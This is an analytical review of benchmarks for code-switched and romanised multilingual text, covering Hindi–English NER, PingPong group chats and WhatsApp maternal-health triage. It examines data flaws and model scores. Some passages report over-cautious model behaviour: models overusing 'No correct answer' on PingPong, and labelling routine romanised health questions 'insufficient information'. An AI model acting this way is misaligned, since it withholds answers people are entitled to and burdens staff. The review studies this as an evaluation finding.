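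They removed several kinds of text that turn up in real messages. Their filters removed duplicates, abuse and anything shorter than five words or symbols, including the fragment "@enlightenedme bas ek hi" ("just one"). During labelling, they also removed sentences that were in a single language, included a third language, or lacked relevant tags or names.

Three graduate-level annotators labelled every item. For all tasks except the matrix language, they corrected a draft made by software, changing 15% to 19% of the word labels. The annotators agreed closely, although starting from the same draft probably raised their agreement. Using drafts may also inflate the scores of the model that wrote them. Llama 3.3 drafted the translations and got the highest zero-shot translation scores when Sheth and colleagues tested it against the corrected versions.

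### What fine-tuning added

In the published version of the paper by Sheth and colleagues, the best fine-tuned models reached an F1 of 95.25 for recognizing names and 98.77 for identifying the matrix language. The table includes Aya Expanse 8B, an open model that the same group fine-tuned, to show where such gains come from. Its scores are from the model pages *COMI-LINGUA-NER* (2026) and *COMI-LINGUA-MLI* (2026), published by the group's institute, IITGN.

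| Model | Names, no example | Names, one example | Matrix language, no example | Matrix language, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.1 | 76.0 | 98.1 | 98.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.7 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 98.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.8 | 78.4 | 73.1 | 98.2 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 59.9 | 79.2 | 74.3 | 89.0 |

Fine-tuning raised Aya's score for names to 94.9, 35 points above zero-shot, but a single example had already raised it by 19 points. One example can show a model the required format and how the annotators draw their distinctions, but it can't teach the model much Hindi. Some of those distinctions aren't obvious. An example on the names page labels "Madame Tussauds" an organisation, though a reader could reasonably call a wax museum a location. A large part of the zero-shot shortfall therefore comes from unfamiliar instructions, not from mixed language.

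Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one example matched the best fine-tuned model at identifying the matrix language, but this task may be much easier than it sounds. Every model had a precision of about 98% or more, even Gemini 1.5 Flash, which gave the right answer for only 21.4% of sentences. That could happen if nearly all the sentences have Hindi grammar, in which case always answering "Hindi" would score about as well as fine-tuning. It could also happen if models often gave no answer, and Sheth and colleagues report blank replies from Gemini. The number of Hindi and English sentences in the test set would show whether the first explanation is right.

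Some errors come from the mixed text. Models often labelled English words written in Devanagari, such as "कोड" ("code"), as Hindi, and they cut some longer sentences short.

### Why a held-out test isn't new text

Sheth and colleagues randomly chose 5,000 items per task for testing and left the rest, about 20,000, for training. The two sets therefore have the same sources, filters and annotators, so the fine-tuned models' scores measure performance only on similar text.

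The training and test sets may be even more similar because the articles were split into sentences before the random division, so sentences from the same news story can end up in both sets. If the model learns from a training sentence that "Pichai" is a person, a test sentence from the same story becomes easier.

A model can also learn patterns that hold only in one collection. For example, *Unsupervised Self-Training for Sentiment Analysis of Code-Switched Data* (2021) reports that in SentiMix, a well-known set of Hindi–English tweets labelled for sentiment, negative tweets are more likely to contain a lot of Hindi. A classifier could use the amount of Hindi as a shortcut and score well on the test tweets, which have a similar distribution. The shortcut would produce errors on posts where people also praise things in Hindi. In the Spanish–English tweets from the same competition, positive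 and negative posts both leaned towards Spanish, so the amount of Spanish would be a poor guide to sentiment.

*Share What You Already Know* (2024) found that 2,600 of SentiMix's 14,000 training sentences were also in its validation set, which developers use to choose between versions of a model. With that much overlap, they may choose the version that memorised the most training sentences.

### Training on Hindi–English and testing on other mixed text

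In a more demanding test, Kodali, Shivkumar and colleagues fine-tuned models on three Hindi–English sentiment datasets together, then tested them on Tamil–English and Malayalam–English comments without training them on either language pair. The platform also changed, since SentiMix consists of tweets and the comments came from YouTube.

Their main interest was model merging, which combines the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of two versions of one model:

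merged weights = original weights + λ × (adapted weights − original weights)

If λ is 0.5, every weight moves halfway from the original to the adapted version. The aim is to benefit from the adaptation without losing too much of the original's abilities. The researchers chose λ using validation data and then fine-tuned the merged model on Hindi–English sentiment.

They tried two adapted versions, one trained further on unlabelled mixed text and the other trained on English sentences to classify sentiment. The table compares average F1 on the three Hindi–English test sets with F1 on the two new language pairs.

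| Model and preparation | Hindi–English | Tamil–English | Malayalam–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, fine-tuning only | 66 | 61 | 58 |
| XLM-R, merged with mixed-text version | 68 | 59 | 57 |
| XLM-R, merged with English-sentiment version | 67 | 65 | 62 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning only | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, merged with mixed-text version | 66 | 64 | 64 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, merged with English-sentiment version | 66 | 68 | 67 |

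The best method on Hindi–English was not the best on the other pairs. For XLM-R, merging with the mixed-text version added two points on Hindi–English but lowered the transfer scores for both Tamil and Malayalam. Merging with the English version added only about 0.3 points on Hindi–English but about four points on each of the other two. A developer choosing between them by the Hindi–English score would therefore have picked the worse model for Tamil and Malayalam. The pattern was similar but weaker for Llama. These differences are small, and the transfer scores are reported without any measure of variation between runs, so the comparison needs repeating.

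The drop from 66 to 61 and 58 doesn't isolate the effect of domain shift, because the new comments may be harder or easier to classify. To check this, the researchers would have needed to train a model on Tamil–English comments and test it on the same items. The Tamil test set's label counts add up to only 661, although its stated size is 1,231.

Training on Hindi–English transferred better than training on English alone, by nine points on both pairs for XLM-R and by eight and five points for Llama. Kodali and colleagues conclude that training on mixed-language data prepares a model better for a new mixed pair. That seems likely, but the Hindi–English training data was also nearly three times as large (24,652 items against 8,544), and much of it was informal social-media text. Either difference could explain part of the advantage.

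Models can sometimes detect hate speech in code-mixed posts without training on code-mixed data. In *Improving code-mixed hate detection by native sample mixing* (2024), XLM-R scored 60 on mixed Hindi–English posts after training only on Hindi posts, close to the best score of 63 with other training sets. But MuRIL, a model designed for Indian languages, scored just 13 after the same Hindi training, so a good transfer result for one model is weak evidence that another will transfer well.

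### Differences within Hindi–English

Changing the language pair is a large shift. Users of a Hindi–English system are more likely to encounter a smaller shift, such as a change of platform or community.

The prompted Llama 3.3 70B gives the clearest sign that such changes matter. It scored 40, 39 and 65 on the three Hindi–English sentiment sets, with the same task and prompt each time. Fine-tuned XLM-R also scored highest on the third set, but its scores of 62, 63 and 74 were closer together. Kodali and colleagues suspect that the third set contains less noisy text. Its posts could also express sentiment more plainly, or its annotators could have been more consistent, so the gap may not be due only to spelling and slang.

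Performance also depends on which language dominates a post. *Progressive Sentiment Analysis for Code-Switched Text Data* (2022) divided mixed posts by their dominant language and tested a classifier trained only on a separate source dataset. In Spanish–English, Hindi–English and Tamil–English, the classifier did better on posts dominated by the language with more resources. A single Hindi–English score can therefore hide weaker performance for people who use less English.

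Regional differences are harder to assess. *Representativeness as a Forgotten Lesson for Multilingual and Code-switched Data Collection* (Doğruöz, Sitaram and Yong, 2023) examined 68 datasets to understand why systems for code-switched text had made so little progress. It notes that people code-switch in many regions and language combinations, yet most of the datasets involve English. The paper reviews how researchers collect and prepare data, so it doesn't give scores for models trained on text from one region and tested on text from another.

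None of the experiments above trains on Hindi–English posts from one region or year and tests on posts from another. The models trained for transfer were also small, with about a billion parameters or fewer. In a later survey, Sheth and colleagues likewise conclude that fine-tuning improves performance on familiar data but limits generalisation to unseen language pairs. It is unclear how far this applies to the strongest models of late 2026, because they were trained on far more varied text and often need no fine-tuning.

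### Recent models on romanised instructions

*Indi-RomCoM* (Das, Parmar and colleagues, June 2026) is a benchmark that tests some newer models, though on generated text. It takes 100 items from each of seven existing tasks, including school mathematics, sentiment, inference, word analogies and detecting toxic messages. The versions it tests mix English with Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati or Tamil at three levels, making 8,400 items in total.

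The researchers obtained each item in the Indian language, sorted the words that could be switched into five categories, and switched words from more of these categories at each level. They then used software to convert the Indian scripts to Latin letters.

The levels are called 25%, 50% and 75%, but the researchers measured the average share of English words replaced as 25%, 29% and 36%. At the 25% level, the average was 0.4% for inference and 85% for toxic messages. One mathematics problem, shown as an example of 50% Hindi mixing, is entirely in English.

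The romanised spelling isn't always what a person would type. One explanation in Tamil spells the word for "question" as "ghelvi", but Tamil speakers usually write "kelvi". Das and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underrepresent phonetic spelling and mixing within words.

Their quality checks don't resolve these doubts. They measured whether the meaning had survived by comparing the letters in the mixed text with those in the English original, which gives higher scores to text that keeps more words in English. Bilingual raters agreed moderately well on how natural the sentences sounded, but this doesn't show that they found them natural.

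The table gives average accuracy over the seven tasks and four languages for some of the 19 models. Sarvam-30B is an Indian model with extra training in Indian languages.

| Model | English | Lightest mixing | Heaviest mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.7% | 63.4% | 61.2% |
| Sarvam-30B | 64.2% | 59.8% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61.4% | 56.2% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.6% | 51.5% | 50.5% |
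| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.1% | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Mistral-3B | 37.2% | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.5% | 34.7% | 33.8% |

Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B have identical results to the last decimal, so at least two of those rows are probably mistakes. Without these three models, the average loss was 3.6 points at the lightest level and 5.2 at the heaviest.

Das and colleagues describe a severe decline as mixing increases, but about 70% of the average loss occurred at the lightest level of mixing. Llama 3.1 8B lost less than a point between the lightest and heaviest levels. Something that all the mixed versions share may therefore matter more than the amount of mixing. One possible factor is the Latin spelling, and a study of WhatsApp health questions measures its effect separately. Another is the instruction to reply in the same language and script as the input, which is harder to follow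 for a romanised mixture than for English.

Many models didn't follow that instruction. By the researchers' count, Claude Opus 4.6 fell back into English in 36% of its replies, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 45% and Llama 3.1 70B in 98%, compared with 26% for Sarvam-30B. The measure is doubtful, however, because it gave 99.9% for models fine-tuned on mixed text, which Das and colleagues attribute to the Latin letters in the replies. It may have counted romanised Hindi as English for other models too. Replying in English also doesn't mean that a model misunderstood. Llama 3.1 70B had one of the highest rates but lost only four points of accuracy.

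Accuracy was highest for Hindi and lowest for Gujarati. Models scored lowest on word analogies and toxic messages, and most got fewer than half of the toxic-message items right. The labels are balanced, so always giving the same answer should score about 50%, and scores below that suggest that refusals or unusable replies contributed. Das and colleagues see the low scores as a safety gap in models that learned about harm mainly in English. By their measure, the toxic messages also contain very little English, so they mainly test romanised Indian languages.

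### New text or an unfamiliar task

A model can fail on a new benchmark because either the text or the task is unfamiliar. The English versions in Indi-RomCoM help separate these causes because only the text changes. Claude Opus 4.6 got 31.3% of the items wrong in English and 38.8% wrong at the heaviest level of mixing, so the mixed text accounts for only 7.5 percentage points of the error rate at that level.

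Giving models three mixed-language examples raised accuracy by 7% to 8% across the groups of models, but the gap between English and mixed text hardly changed. Das and colleagues conclude that the examples helped models give answers in the right form but did not improve their understanding of mixed language.

Fine-tuning on mixed items had a much larger effect, raising Llama 3.1 8B's score from about 48% to 86.4%. Mixing had lowered this model's score by only about two points, so most of the improvement must have come from learning the tasks and their answer formats, assuming the researchers scored both versions in a similar way. As in the satire study, the same methods produced the training and test items, so the model may not do as well on messages that people typed themselves.

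## Group chats in five language combinations

Most of the test items discussed so far are separate sentences, questions or posts. In a chat, people answer each other, sometimes several messages late, so a reader has to work out what each message responds to as well as what its words mean. Farhansyah, Zhafran and colleagues (2026), in *PingPong*, built a benchmark from 500 chats, with 100 in each of five language combinations:

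- Indonesian and English;
- Hausa and English;
- Javanese, Indonesian and English;
- Sundanese, Indonesian and English;
- Algerian Arabic, Standard Arabic and French.

### How people wrote the chats

For each combination, 50 chats had two participants, 25 had three and 25 had four. The participants spent 15 minutes on Discord, a messaging platform, discussing a topic the researchers had set. The researchers encouraged them to mix languages whenever it felt natural, and they could use Discord's reply button to answer a particular earlier message. Depending on the languages, the average chat had 60 to 99 turns but only 410 to 494 words.

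The PingPong chats are elicited text, although Farhansyah and colleagues call them natural. Participants chatted for a scheduled 15 minutes on a set topic and had to avoid names and offensive language. Such short, planned sessions leave out long pauses and most of the shared history that people rely on when they message friends or family. By comparison, the chats in *REALTALK* (2025) ran for 21 days and contain gaps of up to 27.9 hours between messages and one run of 68 messages from the same person.

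The instructions encouraged mixing, which may also have had an effect. The average switch-point fraction ranged from 0.19 in the Hausa chats to 0.47 in the Sundanese ones, roughly two to five times the rate in Pratapa and colleagues' tweets. Some communities mix this much, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap.

The chats also came from few people. The Indonesian–English set had only 11 contributors, all men aged 18 to 24. Its 100 chats had 275 participants in total, counting each man once for every chat he joined, so each must have joined about 25 chats on average, or more if some contributors only wrote questions and summaries.

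### Human chats and GPT-4o's chats

The researchers also had GPT-4o write chats on the same topics. The table gives the results for two speakers. "Replies" is the total number of messages, across 50 chats, marked as answering a particular earlier message. Higher naturalness ratings are better.

| Languages | CMI, people | CMI, GPT-4o | Replies, people | Replies, GPT-4o | Naturalness, people | Naturalness, GPT-4o |
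|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian–English | 0.491 | 0.711 | 482 | 1 | 2.72 | 2.69 |
| Hausa–English | 0.370 | 0.374 | 747 | 2 | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| Javanese–Indonesian–English | 0.467 | 0.733 | 1,049 | 9 | 2.63 | 2.37 |
| Sundanese–Indonesian–English | 0.734 | 0.719 | 831 | 1 | 2.84 | 2.12 |
| Algerian–Standard Arabic–French | 0.565 | 0.169 | 182 | 0 | 2.97 | 1.21 |
| Average | 0.525 | 0.541 | 658.2 | 2.6 | 2.73 | 2.18 |

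On average, the human and GPT-4o chats have almost the same CMI, but people marked about 13 replies per chat, while GPT-4o marked one in every 19 chats. The averages are close partly by coincidence, because GPT-4o mixed far more than people did in Indonesian and Javanese and far less in Algerian Arabic. Hausa is a clearer example, because the human and GPT-4o chats in that language have similar CMIs and similar switch-point fractions (0.202 for people and 0.189 for GPT-4o), yet the human chats contain 747 replies and GPT-4o's contain 2.

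The average reply distance, or how many messages back a reply points, was 2.729 for people and 0.048 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's average is so low because chats without replies seem to count as zero. In Indonesian–English, for example, one reply in 50 chats gives an average of 0.02. In two-person chats, the few replies GPT-4o marked mostly pointed to the previous message. In four-person chats, it marked nearly two replies per chat, while people marked about 35.

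People also shared the conversation less equally than the speakers in GPT-4o's chats. Farhansyah and colleagues' measure of imbalance was 1.37 in human chats with two speakers and 3.26 with four, compared with 1.02 and 1.12 in GPT-4o's. People often sent several messages in a row, which rarely happened in GPT-4o's chats.

These differences are large and appear in all five combinations, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. However, they come from one 2024 model and one prompt, which allowed replies but didn't ask for a realistic number of them. A newer model, or the same model given a few human chats as examples, might produce chats much closer to human ones.

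The evidence on naturalness is weaker. Most of the average gap comes from the Algerian chats, in which GPT-4o hardly mixed languages. In Indonesian and Hausa, raters saw almost no difference between human and GPT-4o chats with two speakers, and they slightly preferred GPT-4o's Hausa chats with three or four. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) likewise found that people mistook discussions written by GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B for human ones 39% of the time. A chat can therefore seem natural to a reader without having the reply structure of a human one.

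### Working out who is answering what

Measures of language mixing don't capture this structure because they use only the language of each word. Suppose Rina writes "besok lunch jam 12?" ("lunch at 12 tomorrow?"). Before answering, Budi asks when their essay is due, and Rina tells him it's today at 5. He then answers "ok, but aku agak telat ya" ("OK, but I'll be a bit late").

Budi's message could mean that he'll be late for lunch, if he is answering the first message, or that he'll hand in his essay late, if he is answering the latest one. CMI and the switch-point fraction are the same for both readings because the words and their order don't change. On Discord, the reply button would show which message he was answering, but a model that receives only the messages in order has to infer it.

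Models can also misidentify conversation threads in a single language. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify Conversation Threads in Collaborative Learning* (2025) had models label which remarks belonged together in high-school students' conversations. They agreed best with human coders on direct pairs, such as a question and its answer, but had much more trouble when a speaker returned to an earlier idea after an interruption. *Discourse Coherence and Response-Guided Context Rewriting for Multi-Party Dialogue Generation* (2026) reports that even strong models sometimes merge topics from separate threads, because a plain list of messages doesn't show who is replying to whom.

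*LongSocialBench* (Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models follow discussions written entirely in English. It has 1,462 multiple-choice questions, such as where a debate changed direction, about 94 complete discussions from Reddit, Hacker News and Stack Exchange. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 63.0%, compared with 72.4% for human readers. On average, the 18 models scored 43.9% with the full discussion, 40.4% with the comments shuffled and 38.0% with at most the question and its answer options. More than half of the small gain from reading the discussion therefore came from the order of the comments.

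Discussion length explained little of the difficulty, since its correlation with accuracy was only −0.18. But the typical discussion was about 73,000 tokens long, while PingPong's chats average about 650 to 1,120 tokens. Replies should be easier to follow in a short chat. These results therefore show that threads can be hard to follow without any language mixing, but not how much following threads lowers scores on PingPong.

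### Questions, summaries and topics

Farhansyah and colleagues tested models on three tasks:

- **Questions.** Each has five options, the last of which is "No correct answer". Some questions are answerable, but only with reasoning and outside knowledge. Others are unanswerable because the writer has, for example, negated a fact or swapped one person or thing for another.
- **Summaries.** The model writes three to five sentences in one of the chat's languages. The researchers scored it against summaries that people wrote.
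- **Topics.** The model assigns the chat to one of five categories, such as education or daily life.

The table shows average scores for the seven general-purpose models that the researchers tested on all five combinations, without worked examples or a reasoning step. The question scores cover only answerable questions, and the last column shows what a model would score by always naming the most common topic.

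| Languages | CMI | Questions | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | Topics | Most common topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian–English | 0.472 | 9.8% | 22.3 | 51.4% | 32% |
| Hausa–English | 0.352 | 51.7% | 11.7 | 46.5% | 51% |
| Javanese–Indonesian–English | 0.467 | 30.0% | 21.8 | 45.6% | 40% |
| Sundanese–Indonesian–English | 0.757 | 88.8% | 26.2 | 45.7% | 48% |
| Algerian–Standard Arabic–French | 0.568 | 36.9% | 5.5 | 45.3% | 24% |

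Models score by far the highest on questions about the Sundanese chats, which are the most heavily mixed. They score lowest on the Indonesian–English chats, although Indonesian is much more common online than Sundanese. Neither the amount of mixing nor the models' knowledge of the languages easily explains this order. Separate groups wrote the questions for each set, so the Indonesian questions were probably much harder, or their answer key has problems.

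An average of 9.8% is also about half of what random guessing would give, probably because models chose "No correct answer" too often. Qwen2.5 7B got 4.6% of the answerable Indonesian–English questions right but about 60% of the unanswerable ones. Sailor2, a model for South-East Asian languages, did better on the answerable questions, with 27.7% right compared with about 11% of the unanswerable ones.

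The prompt may have encouraged this by instructing models to choose "No correct answer" if a question didn't match the conversation. The question writers had to ask things that the conversation alone couldn't answer, so a model that followed the prompt cautiously would reject many good questions.

The topic scores have a similar weakness. Each label is the topic the researchers assigned, and the categories overlap, so a chat about work culture, for instance, could reasonably count as daily life. On the Hausa and Sundanese sets, the average model did slightly worse than it would have by always giving the same answer.

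Regional models had mixed results, although Farhansyah and colleagues conclude that they generally do better. Sailor2 had the highest score on Indonesian–English questions, but on topics it got 17% to 22%, about what guessing would give. Sahabat-AI, an Indonesian version of Gemma, scored within two points of Gemma 2 9B on questions in all three Indonesian combinations. SILMA, an Arabic model, scored zero on both questions and topics in the Algerian set, probably because its replies were unusable.

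### Reasoning and worked examples

Asking the seven models to reason before answering raised their average question score from 10% to 18% on the Indonesian–English set, still below guessing, and from 30% to 38% on the Javanese set. The Sundanese and Hausa averages changed by about three points or less. Most of the average gain on the Algerian set came from Qwen2.5 3B, which rose from 25% to 92%. The 92% is probably an error, since no other model exceeded 53%. Aya 23's Algerian score without reasoning is listed as 28% in the main results but 14% in the appendix, so small differences on this benchmark mean little.

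Reasoning mostly made summaries worse. Across the three Indonesian combinations, it lowered word overlap with the human summaries (ROUGE-1) in 26 of 27 cases. The one clear exception was the Algerian set, where it helped most models.

A worked example made little difference to the question scores and often lowered them slightly. But examples improved many summaries, especially in Hausa and Arabic. With three examples, Qwen3 8B's ROUGE-1 score on Hausa rose from 3 to 23. These examples contained summaries but not the chats they described, so the gain probably came from showing the model which language and form to use.

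### Mixing three languages

Only one of the 25 earlier datasets that Farhansyah and colleagues list is trilingual. Average question scores were 30%, 89% and 37% on PingPong's three trilingual sets, and 10% and 52% on its two bilingual sets. A third language therefore had no consistent effect, but the questions differ so much that a real effect could be hidden.

CMI also gives little information about a third language. Under the original formula, a chat with 60% Indonesian and 40% English words has a CMI of 40, and so does one with 60% Indonesian, 20% English and 20% Javanese. PingPong must use another version, since some of its scores are above the original's maximum. The share of words in each language would be more informative.

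Some newer trilingual tests are partly synthetic. For *IndicTriMix* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote sentences that each combined English and Hindi with either Gujarati or Bengali, and trilingual experts then labelled the language of every word. The model was prompted to vary the order of the languages and imitate how multilingual people combine them.

In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) studied 42 students in Curaçao and Aruba, where many people use Dutch, English, Spanish and a local creole, Papiamentu or Papiamento. Each student had two five-minute conversations with a chatbot. The students switched languages between messages but rarely within one, and English dominated. The creole and Spanish together made up 15% of messages about university life and 24% of messages about local food and culture.

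These students were talking to a chatbot, while the PingPong participants were talking to other people. That could partly explain why one group mixed languages so much more within messages, though the instructions and communities also differed. A trilingual benchmark should probably include both mixing within messages and switching between them, since people who switch between messages need a system that can follow the change.

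### Whether mixing caused the low scores

PingPong has no monolingual or translated version of its chats, so its scores can't show how much the mixing lowered accuracy. Farhansyah and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compare the difficulty of the languages either, because each set contains different conversations. Length is unlikely to explain the models' errors on chats of under 500 words, but difficult questions, missed links between replies and earlier messages, and weak knowledge of Hausa or Algerian Arabic are all plausible causes.

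The results support the claim that small models perform poorly on several of these tasks, but not the paper's broader conclusion that state-of-the-art models still struggle with natural code-switching between several people. All the models tested were open ones with 3 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller and weaker than the best models of late 2026.

*CS-Sum* (Suresh, Surana and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a matched control. Native speakers translated existing English chats into mixed Mandarin–English, Tamil–English and Malay–English, and models summarised the translated chats in English. Every chat therefore has an English original, but the researchers didn't run the same models on the originals. Instead, they compared the scores with the best published results for English, which came from other models.

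In one test, each model translated the mixed chat into English before summarising it. This raised the ROUGE-L score in 12 of 30 combinations of model and language and lowered it in 18. These results don't rule out language mixing as a cause of poor summaries, because a model that misinterprets a message will also mistranslate it.

In one Malay–English chat, Pam tells Lauren "Aku akan call kau in the morning" ("I'll call you in the morning"), but Qwen2.5 7B wrote that Pam's manager would contact Lauren. By GPT-4o's count, the nine open models attributed statements to the wrong speaker in an average of 55% of their Tamil–English summaries, compared with 21% for each of the other pairs. The chats came from the same English collections, so their reply structure should be similar. The language of a chat therefore seems to affect how well small models keep track of who said what, although the cause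 could be weak Tamil rather than code-switching.

A newer experiment by Kim and colleagues does have a matched control. It used the same 182 conversations in each condition and changed the user's language between turns. Accuracy stayed stable in five leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. This is good evidence that strong models can handle the kind of switching Bush and colleagues observed, at least between English and German, Chinese, Spanish or Arabic. However, the messages were translations, each in one language, and each conversation had only one user, so the experiment did not test the mixed sentences or crossing replies found in group chats.

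## Health questions sent by WhatsApp in India

*Script Gap* (Khullar and colleagues, 2025) uses 3,153 messages that pregnant women, mothers and caregivers had sent to a maternal-health service in India. These messages are natural text, whereas the PingPong participants chatted on topics that researchers had set. The messages are in English, Nepali and five Indian languages (Hindi, Kannada, Marathi, Punjabi and Telugu). More than half are romanised, including 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones.

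Two of the Hindi messages ask about vaccination. One reads "Tika kb lgega isko" ("when will this one get the vaccine") and the other "2 teka kab lagega baby ko" ("when will baby get the second vaccine"). The two writers use three of the same Hindi words but spell each one differently.

Romanisation and code-switching are different but often occur together. The first message is entirely in Hindi, while the second also contains the English word "baby". A model could answer either message wrongly because of the Latin letters, the spelling or the vagueness of the question. For the second message, the mix of languages could also be a cause.

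### Sorting messages by urgency

Models had to label each message as an emergency, a non-emergency or having "insufficient information" to decide. The prompts instructed them to choose "emergency" when unsure between that and "insufficient information". In a trial on 500 messages, adding triage rules and a list of emergency symptoms hardly changed GPT-4o's weighted F1 (76.1 to 76.7) but raised the share of emergencies it found from 53% to 61%.

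The five strongest models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Llama 4, Qwen3-80B and DeepSeek. F1 was 5 to 12 points lower on romanised messages than on messages in native script, depending on the model, and 8.5 points lower on average. The largest gap for one model in one language was 24 points. The table gives weighted F1 for two of the models.

| Language | GPT-4o, native script | GPT-4o, romanised | Qwen3-80B, native script | Qwen3-80B, romanised |
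|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 82.6 | 79.9 | 82.0 | 77.8 |
| Kannada | 77.8 | 75.0 | 81.8 | 59.5 |
| Marathi | 68.6 | 64.9 | 67.4 | 55.9 |
| Nepali | 80.7 | 71.8 | 80.1 | 68.3 |
| Punjabi | 86.5 | 78.3 | 85.0 | 73.5 |
| Telugu | 81.5 | 73.1 | 77.6 | 66.6 |

In native script, the two models score within about four points of each other in every language, and Qwen3 is ahead in Kannada. On romanised Kannada, Qwen3 is 15.5 points behind. A health service that compared the models only in native script could therefore choose the wrong one for most of its users.

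Both models did best on romanised Hindi, probably because it is the most common kind of romanised Indian text online. Testing only in Hindi would therefore understate the problem.

### English words in romanised messages

Code-switching doesn't seem to be the main cause of the gap. The top five models averaged 80.3 on romanised messages that also mixed in another language, nearly always English, and 70.4 on those that didn't. Khullar and colleagues suggest that English words help models interpret text that is otherwise hard to decode. This fits the earlier experiments in which English nouns raised scores on Arabic questions.

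The two groups contain different messages, though. Someone who knows the English name of a symptom may also describe it more precisely, and mixing may be more common in the languages that models handle best. The ten-point difference is large, but it doesn't show that adding English to a given message would help by that much.

### Where the extra errors fell

Writing questions in Latin letters instead of native script mainly affected how models handled non-emergencies. They labeled 12.8% of these "insufficient information" in native script and 25.2% in Latin letters. The share of emergencies they identified correctly fell only slightly, from 66.8% to 65.4%.

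The models missed about a third of emergencies in either script, which is a bigger safety problem than the difference between scripts. The harm from the extra "insufficient information" labels depends on how the service handles them. If it asks a follow-up question, a woman asking about vaccines takes another minute to get her answer, but if it sends every unclear message to a nurse, the nurse has to read twice as many routine questions before reaching the urgent ones.

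The wording of the prompts may have contributed. They define "insufficient information" as including "vague, incomplete, or poorly written messages", and a model could easily classify "kb lgega" as poorly written. At least one prompt also told models not to penalise informal or ungrammatical messages, so the instructions conflicted. Rerunning the test without "poorly written" would be an easy way to find out how much the phrase matters.

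Some of the published examples also differ in more than script. Claude correctly labelled a native-script question about when children should get vaccinated as a non-emergency, but labelled the romanized "Tika kb lgega isko" as insufficient. The second message uses "isko" ("this one") without identifying the person, so the missing context, as well as the script, could have affected the label.

### Whether the script is the cause

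Different people wrote the native-script and romanised messages, so the gap between the two sets could reflect differences in what people asked rather than the script. Khullar and colleagues ran two controls that kept the content the same.

The first comparison gave models 453 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, each in both native and Latin script. Scores were on average 5.4 points lower in Latin script. Since only the script differed, this is good evidence that Latin letters alone can lower accuracy.

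However, software produced the romanised prompts, so their spelling is consistent. They don't shorten "kab" to "kb" or alternate between "tika" and "teka". The 5.4 points therefore exclude any effect of personal spelling and can't be compared directly with the gap on real messages, which also differ in length and content.

In the second control, GPT-4o rewrote the real romanised messages in native script, and the models labelled them again. Qwen3-80B's score rose from 70.5 to 78.0 and GPT-4o's from 75.9 to 80.1. In another version of the paper, with slightly different scores, GPT-4o scored 81.3 on messages that people had written in native script, so the conversion closed about four-fifths of GPT-4o's gap between romanised and native-script messages.

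The English translations help rule out the possibility that any extra processing step raises scores. Translating the native-script messages into English left GPT-4o's score almost unchanged (81.3 to 81.4). Translating the romanised messages into English helped, but less than converting them to native script did (77.5 compared with 80.1).

Conversion changes the script and also corrects the spelling, because "kb" and "kab" have to be converted to the same word. The two controls show that script matters and that script and spelling together explain most of the gap on real messages, but they don't show how much each contributes. Separating their effects would require a third version of each message, in Latin letters but with consistent spelling.

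### Why Latin letters cause difficulty

One common explanation is that tokenisers split romanised text into more tokens. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that its tokeniser needed 1.84 times as many tokens per word for romanised text as for native script, averaged over eight languages, and 2.58 times as many for Tamil.

But the ratio depends on the tokeniser. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) cites earlier work on English-centred models in which romanisation cut token counts by a factor of two to four. So token counts alone can't explain a loss that appears across models with different tokenisers.

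Unfamiliarity with romanised text is a better explanation. *One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (2026) trained small language models on romanised text from the start, and they scored only 0.5% to 1.3% lower on average than equivalent models trained on native script. The alphabet therefore seems to have little effect on scores when a model has seen enough of it. This training text was machine-romanised too, so a model trained on it might still have trouble with spellings like "lgega".

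Khullar and colleagues also measured how uncertain two open models were about each next token of a message. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average was 3.6 bits in native script and 5.6 in Latin letters. These averages are not a reliable measure of confusion, because English scored 4.9, well above native script, and the model surely doesn't understand English worse than Marathi.

### Understanding a message and labelling it

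One Punjabi speaker wrote that she was seven months pregnant and couldn't feel the baby moving. A model interpreted the message as being about a seven-month-old baby who wasn't moving. Changing the labels would not fix this misunderstanding.

In other cases the model interpreted the message correctly but chose the wrong label. Claude correctly paraphrased "Tika kb lgega isko" as a question about the timing of a vaccine, then labelled it insufficient because it mentioned no symptoms. In one HealthBench prompt, someone has a fever and stomach pain three days after colon surgery, which is an emergency. Given the romanised Hindi version, a model identified all three and described them as red flags, but labelled the case "conditionally emergent", one level too low.

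To separate the two kinds of failure, Khullar and colleagues had another model judge whether each explanation captured the main meaning of the message. Its judgments agreed with those of human annotators on 85.8% of a sample of romanised messages (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.705). Weighted F1 still fell by 3.8 points, from 74.8 to 70.9 after rounding, on prompts it judged as understood in both scripts. The score fell by 11.2 points in Kannada and 8.9 in Marathi, but rose by 0.8 in Punjabi.

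The paper goes too far, at least for some languages, in concluding that the failure lies in deciding and not in understanding. If all 453 prompts were available in every language, the judge kept 80% of the Hindi pairs but only 38% of the Telugu pairs and 32% of the Kannada pairs, which would mean that misunderstanding in one script or the other was very common in Telugu and Kannada. The judge also accepted explanations with slight distortions or missing details, and a small detail can determine the triage label.

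Average scores also understate how unstable the labels are. Suppose changing the script turns ten correct labels out of 100 into wrong ones and six wrong labels into correct ones. Accuracy falls by only four points, but at least 16 people would get a different label because of how they typed. The label flip rate measures this instability as the share of matched items whose label changes with the script.

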